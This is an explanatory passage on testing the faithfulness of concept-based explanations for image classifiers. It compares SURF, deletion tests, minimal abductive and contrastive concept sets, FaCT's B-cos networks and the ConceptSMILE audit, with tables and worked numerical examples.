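No one knows the true faithfulness of a published explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests on explanations they had built themselves. They used a ResNet-50 that classifies pictures of everyday objects from the Caltech-101 dataset. The first explanation was perfect, with one concept per class taken directly from the final layer's weights. The second kept these concepts but used random importances, and the third used random concepts as well. A sound test should score each explanation worse than the one before it.

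Each cell shows how often the surrogate chose the same top class as the network, followed by the probability error.

| Test | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| ICE's | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

In ConceptSHAP's test, random concepts scored far better than perfect ones on both of these measures, even though their logit error was much larger (168 against 2). The perfect concepts' low score looks like a training failure, because weights exist that would reproduce the output. Kumar and Ahuja started training at a learning rate of 0.1, which is high for the optimiser they used, so other settings might have helped. But a test is hard to trust if its result depends on how well an extra network trains.

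ICE's test rejects random concepts but gives random importances a perfect score, because it never uses them.

SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, though its probability error is nearly the same for the last two. Its logit error separates them more clearly, rising from 2.70 to 3.17. SURF was bound to give the perfect explanation a perfect score, because that explanation is the final layer rewritten in SURF's own form. But a reader learns very little from one concept per class, which is a good reason to follow Kumar and Ahuja's advice and report SURF alongside a test of interpretability.

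### Seven methods on objects, attributes and age

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven discovery methods on three networks: the object classifier, a network that predicts the attributes of CelebA portraits, and a vision transformer that estimates age from a face. Each method found five concepts per output. One of the methods, CDISCO, finds concept vectors by singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, and ranks them by gradients. A dash means that the method couldn't be applied.

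| Method | Objects: logit error | Objects: probability error | Objects: same top class | Attributes: logit error | Attributes: same answer | Age: error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 6.77 | 50.7% | 32.6 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 5.55 | 76.1% | – |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 6.87 | 19.6% | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 7.75 | 51.0% | – |
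| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 2.83 | 96.6% | – |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | – | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 3.16 | 81.9% | 3.67 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder, the best method on objects, puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Its age explanations miss the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, so if the network estimates 30, the explanation might typically add up to 26 or 34.

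Most surprisingly, ICE's top class on objects matched the network's 98.9% of the time, yet its probability error was 0.628. An invented example with three classes shows how this can happen.

| Class | Network's logit | Explanation's logit | Network's probability | Explanation's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 7 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Horse | 5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Dog | 1 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

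"Zebra" has the highest logit in both columns, so the top-class agreement is perfect. But the logit error is (3 + 4 + 2)/3 = 3, and the probability error is 0.26. The explanation would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the network didn't choose "dog", because the gap between zebra and dog is 6 points in the network's logits but only 1 in the explanation's.

With more classes, the probability error can be large even if each wrong class gets little probability. If an explanation gives the right class a logit 4 points higher than each of 100 others, that class gets only 35% of the probability. If the network gives it 98%, the error is 0.63. But ICE's problem went beyond narrow margins. It almost completely lost the network's order of the classes below the top one. The rank correlation between its logits and the network's was only 0.093, where 1 would mean the same order.

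Kumar and Ahuja suggest that this happens because most of the methods extract each class's concepts only from pictures of that class. Concepts found in dog pictures may describe a zebra poorly, which makes the explanation's "dog" logit for a zebra picture unreliable.

As concepts were added, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP gained little or got worse. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although it had outperformed MCD in a deletion test in its original paper.

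### Bad concepts or unsuitable weights?

SURF multiplies each concept's score by its published importance, but some methods' importances were not designed as weights. CRAFT's importances, for example, are Sobol indices, which lie between 0 and 1 and have no sign.

The coat and grass concepts from the section on discovery show the effect. For a picture with activations (4, 1, 3), the scores are 2 for coat and 0.5 for grass, and the zebra logit is 10. A sum with weights of 5 for coat and 2 for grass would reproduce the logit: 2×5 + 0.5×2 − 1 = 10. SURF instead uses the Sobol indices as weights. These are 0.99 and 0.01 for this picture, so its sum is 2×0.99 + 0.5×0.01 − 1, or about 1. The logit error is therefore about 9, even though the two concepts rebuild the activations exactly.

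CRAFT agreed with the network on only 19.6% of the CelebA attributes, far below the 50% expected from guessing. One possible reason is that its scores and importances are never negative, so its sums lean towards "present", while most attributes are absent from any one portrait.

MCD had an advantage here because Kumar and Ahuja calculated its importances from the network's final-layer weights, which is what SURF's sum requires. Calculating ICE's and CRAFT's importances the same way would show how much of their error comes from the concepts. Multiplying all of a method's importances by one constant wouldn't be enough, because it would hardly change the poor ranking of the classes.

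The linear rule also puts ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage, because it was designed for a nonlinear reconstruction. Kumar and Ahuja object to elaborate surrogates because readers never see them. That is a good reason to use SURF to judge what people are shown, but a high error doesn't prove that a method has found the wrong concepts.

SURF is also limited to the final layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge, because the path from an earlier layer to the output isn't linear. Deletion tests can be used at any layer.

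Even a surrogate that closely matches the model can miss what makes the model accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's output. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in the real costs, an ordinary linear model for 78%, and the surrogate for only 67%. The ordinary linear model would therefore have been a better guide than the surrogate to what drives insurance costs.

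### Minimal sets of concepts

Deletion has improved since Kumar and Ahuja's objections. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a set of concepts rather than a ranking. An abductive explanation is a set that keeps the network's answer the same when all the other concepts on the list are removed. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the answer. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no concept in them can be left out.

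Suppose a classifier answers "zebra" if a picture scores at least 5 points, with stripes worth 6, a mane 3 and four legs 3. Suppose also that a given picture has all three features.

- The smallest sufficient sets are {stripes} and {mane, legs}.
- The smallest sets whose removal changes the answer are {stripes, mane} and {stripes, legs}.

Removing any one feature leaves at least 6 points, so a test that deletes one concept at a time and checks whether the answer changes would detect no change.

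Canizales and colleagues look for such sets in four steps.

1. They learn a linear map from the network's activations to CLIP's image vectors, and another map back.
2. CLIP's text encoder turns each concept on a list of 150 to 300 words into a vector.
3. They erase a set of concepts from a picture's CLIP vector *z* with a new method called Ortho:
 *r* = *z* − *CG*⁺(*C*ᵀ*z* − *t*), where *G* = *C*ᵀ*C*.
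 The columns of *C* are the concept vectors, and *G*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *G*, which replaces the ordinary inverse when that doesn't exist. The list *t* holds the desired scores: 0 for an erased concept and the old score for every other one.
4. They map *r* back to the network's activations and check whether the answer has changed.

Ortho makes the smallest change that produces the desired scores. In the eyebrow example, it finds the activations (0, 2.5), which score 0 for eyebrows and 2 for glasses. Unlike simple subtraction, it leaves the score for glasses intact. This answers the first objection for the concepts on the list, but other concepts can still change.

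The drawback is a larger change to the activations. Removing the eyebrows also weakened glasses, so Ortho had to raise the second activation from 1 to 2.5 to compensate. If the vector for glasses were (0.96, 0.28), which is much closer to the eyebrows vector, the second activation would have to rise to 7.9. The more two concepts overlap, the less the result may resemble a real picture, so solving the first problem can make the second one worse.

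Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasure pushes the vectors slightly outside their normal range, and their checks suggest that it is incomplete and imprecise. They trained a separate linear detector for wheels on a network's activations. Its average score on pictures with wheels fell only from 0.92 to 0.79 after they erased wheels in CLIP's space and mapped the result back. Erasing ears, which the pictures didn't contain, lowered the score to 0.84. For the VGG19 network, mapping the activations to CLIP and back without erasing anything cut one detector's score from 0.99 to 0.44.

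The search also uses a shortcut, because 300 concepts form 2³⁰⁰ possible sets. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into a different one. In the zebra example, a saddle worth −2 points would break this assumption, because mane and legs are sufficient with 6 points, but restoring the saddle leaves only 4. When the researchers restored random concepts to sufficient sets, the answer stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the network and the type of prediction. Many of the sets are therefore sufficient only in some circumstances. The researchers prove that for sets whose removal changes the answer, the shortcut is exact without the assumption, provided the set is minimal.

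The second objection also applies more strongly to sufficient sets. To show that one concept out of 300 is enough, the method has to erase the other 299, which leaves activations far from those of any real picture. A contrastive set usually requires erasing only a few concepts.

In each of the four groups of pictures the paper examines in detail, such as correctly classified cars, five or fewer sets were enough to cover every picture with at least one method of erasure. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a single picture can have hundreds or thousands of valid sets, and one of the search methods tests every set found for one picture on all the others.

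Some of the common sets made sense, such as {harbour} for ships, but others didn't, such as CLIP's {fairy} and {coal} for satellite pictures of annual crops. Such a set may reflect something strange in how the network classifies images, but it could equally come from faulty erasure or a poor concept vector. Canizales and colleagues suspect that VGG19's explanations were the least plausible because of the maps to and from CLIP.

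### Building the sum into the model

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid the need for a surrogate by designing a network whose logits are exact sums of concept contributions. They place a sparse autoencoder inside the network and pass only its reconstruction on to the later layers, so the decision depends on nothing but the concept scores. The remaining layers use B-cos units, which have no constants and compute

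output = (*w* · *x*) × |cos(*w*, *x*)|^(B−1),

where *w* has length one, *x* is the input and B is a fixed number. With *w* = (0.6, 0.8), *x* = (4, 3) and B = 2, the output is 4.8 × 0.96 = 4.6. This equals a weighted sum of the inputs with weights 0.96*w*, and each input contributes 2.3. Because every layer can be rewritten in this way for a given picture, so can the whole network.

The sum is exact, but it doesn't predict what happens if a concept disappears, because the weights depend on the picture. If the second input in the example falls to 0, the output drops to 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.4, a loss of 3.2 rather than 2.3.

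Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran deletion tests. Removing concepts in order of their contributions lowered the logits and the accuracy faster than removing them in order of gradients or Sobol indices. The comparison put the Sobol indices at some disadvantage, because computing them for up to 16,384 concepts takes so many runs of the network that the researchers used only an eighth of CRAFT's usual sampling. Even then, they needed more than 32,000 runs per picture.

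The tests also revealed a few concepts in early layers that were active on every picture. Deleting them immediately ruined the model's accuracy. They probably represent the average picture, so they contribute to every decision but don't help explain any particular one. Ranking concepts by their contributions still worked best when the researchers protected these concepts from deletion.

On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3 points below that of the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. In a user study, 38 volunteers rated its concepts as much easier to interpret than the network's individual units. Early-layer concepts were rated about half a point higher out of five when shown with heatmaps. The published comparison covers only concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean.

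FaCT's concepts are shared between classes, which makes its mistakes easier to trace. When it labelled a picture of basketball "volleyball", concepts that the researchers describe as a ball, jerseys and limbs had contributed to the logits for both sports. The contributions add up exactly to each logit, but the concepts' names can still be wrong. CLIP, used to name concepts automatically, suggested "flexible" for the limbs. Like a bottleneck model, FaCT explains only its own decisions.

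### Auditing the concept scores

Neither SURF nor FaCT's sums can reveal a mislabelled concept, so the measurements need a separate test. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a concept's score responds to the part of the picture where the concept is. MedSAM, which outlines medical structures, and a vision-language model each scored the same 40 photographs of the retina for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations of them and recorded how the scores changed.

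If a score is sound, it should change more when more of the relevant region is hidden. For the vision-language model, the correlation between the change in score and the amount hidden was 0.58 to 0.71 for vessels, depending on the collection of photographs, but only 0.18 to 0.45 for lesions. MedSAM's correlation for lesions was higher, at 0.41 to 0.62. A user might therefore trust the same system on one concept but not on another.

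The researchers also added a logo to the photographs, which shouldn't affect a medical explanation. The regions that mattered for MedSAM's vessel score overlapped by only 25% to 43% with those from before the logo was added.

Both objections to deletion apply to this audit. No real retina has large black patches. Vessels also run through most of the retina, so the high correlation for vessels may partly reflect how much of the picture was black. Mollapour and colleagues tested only the concept scores and involved no diagnosis, so their experiment can't show whether a diagnostic model would use the scores as an explanation claims.
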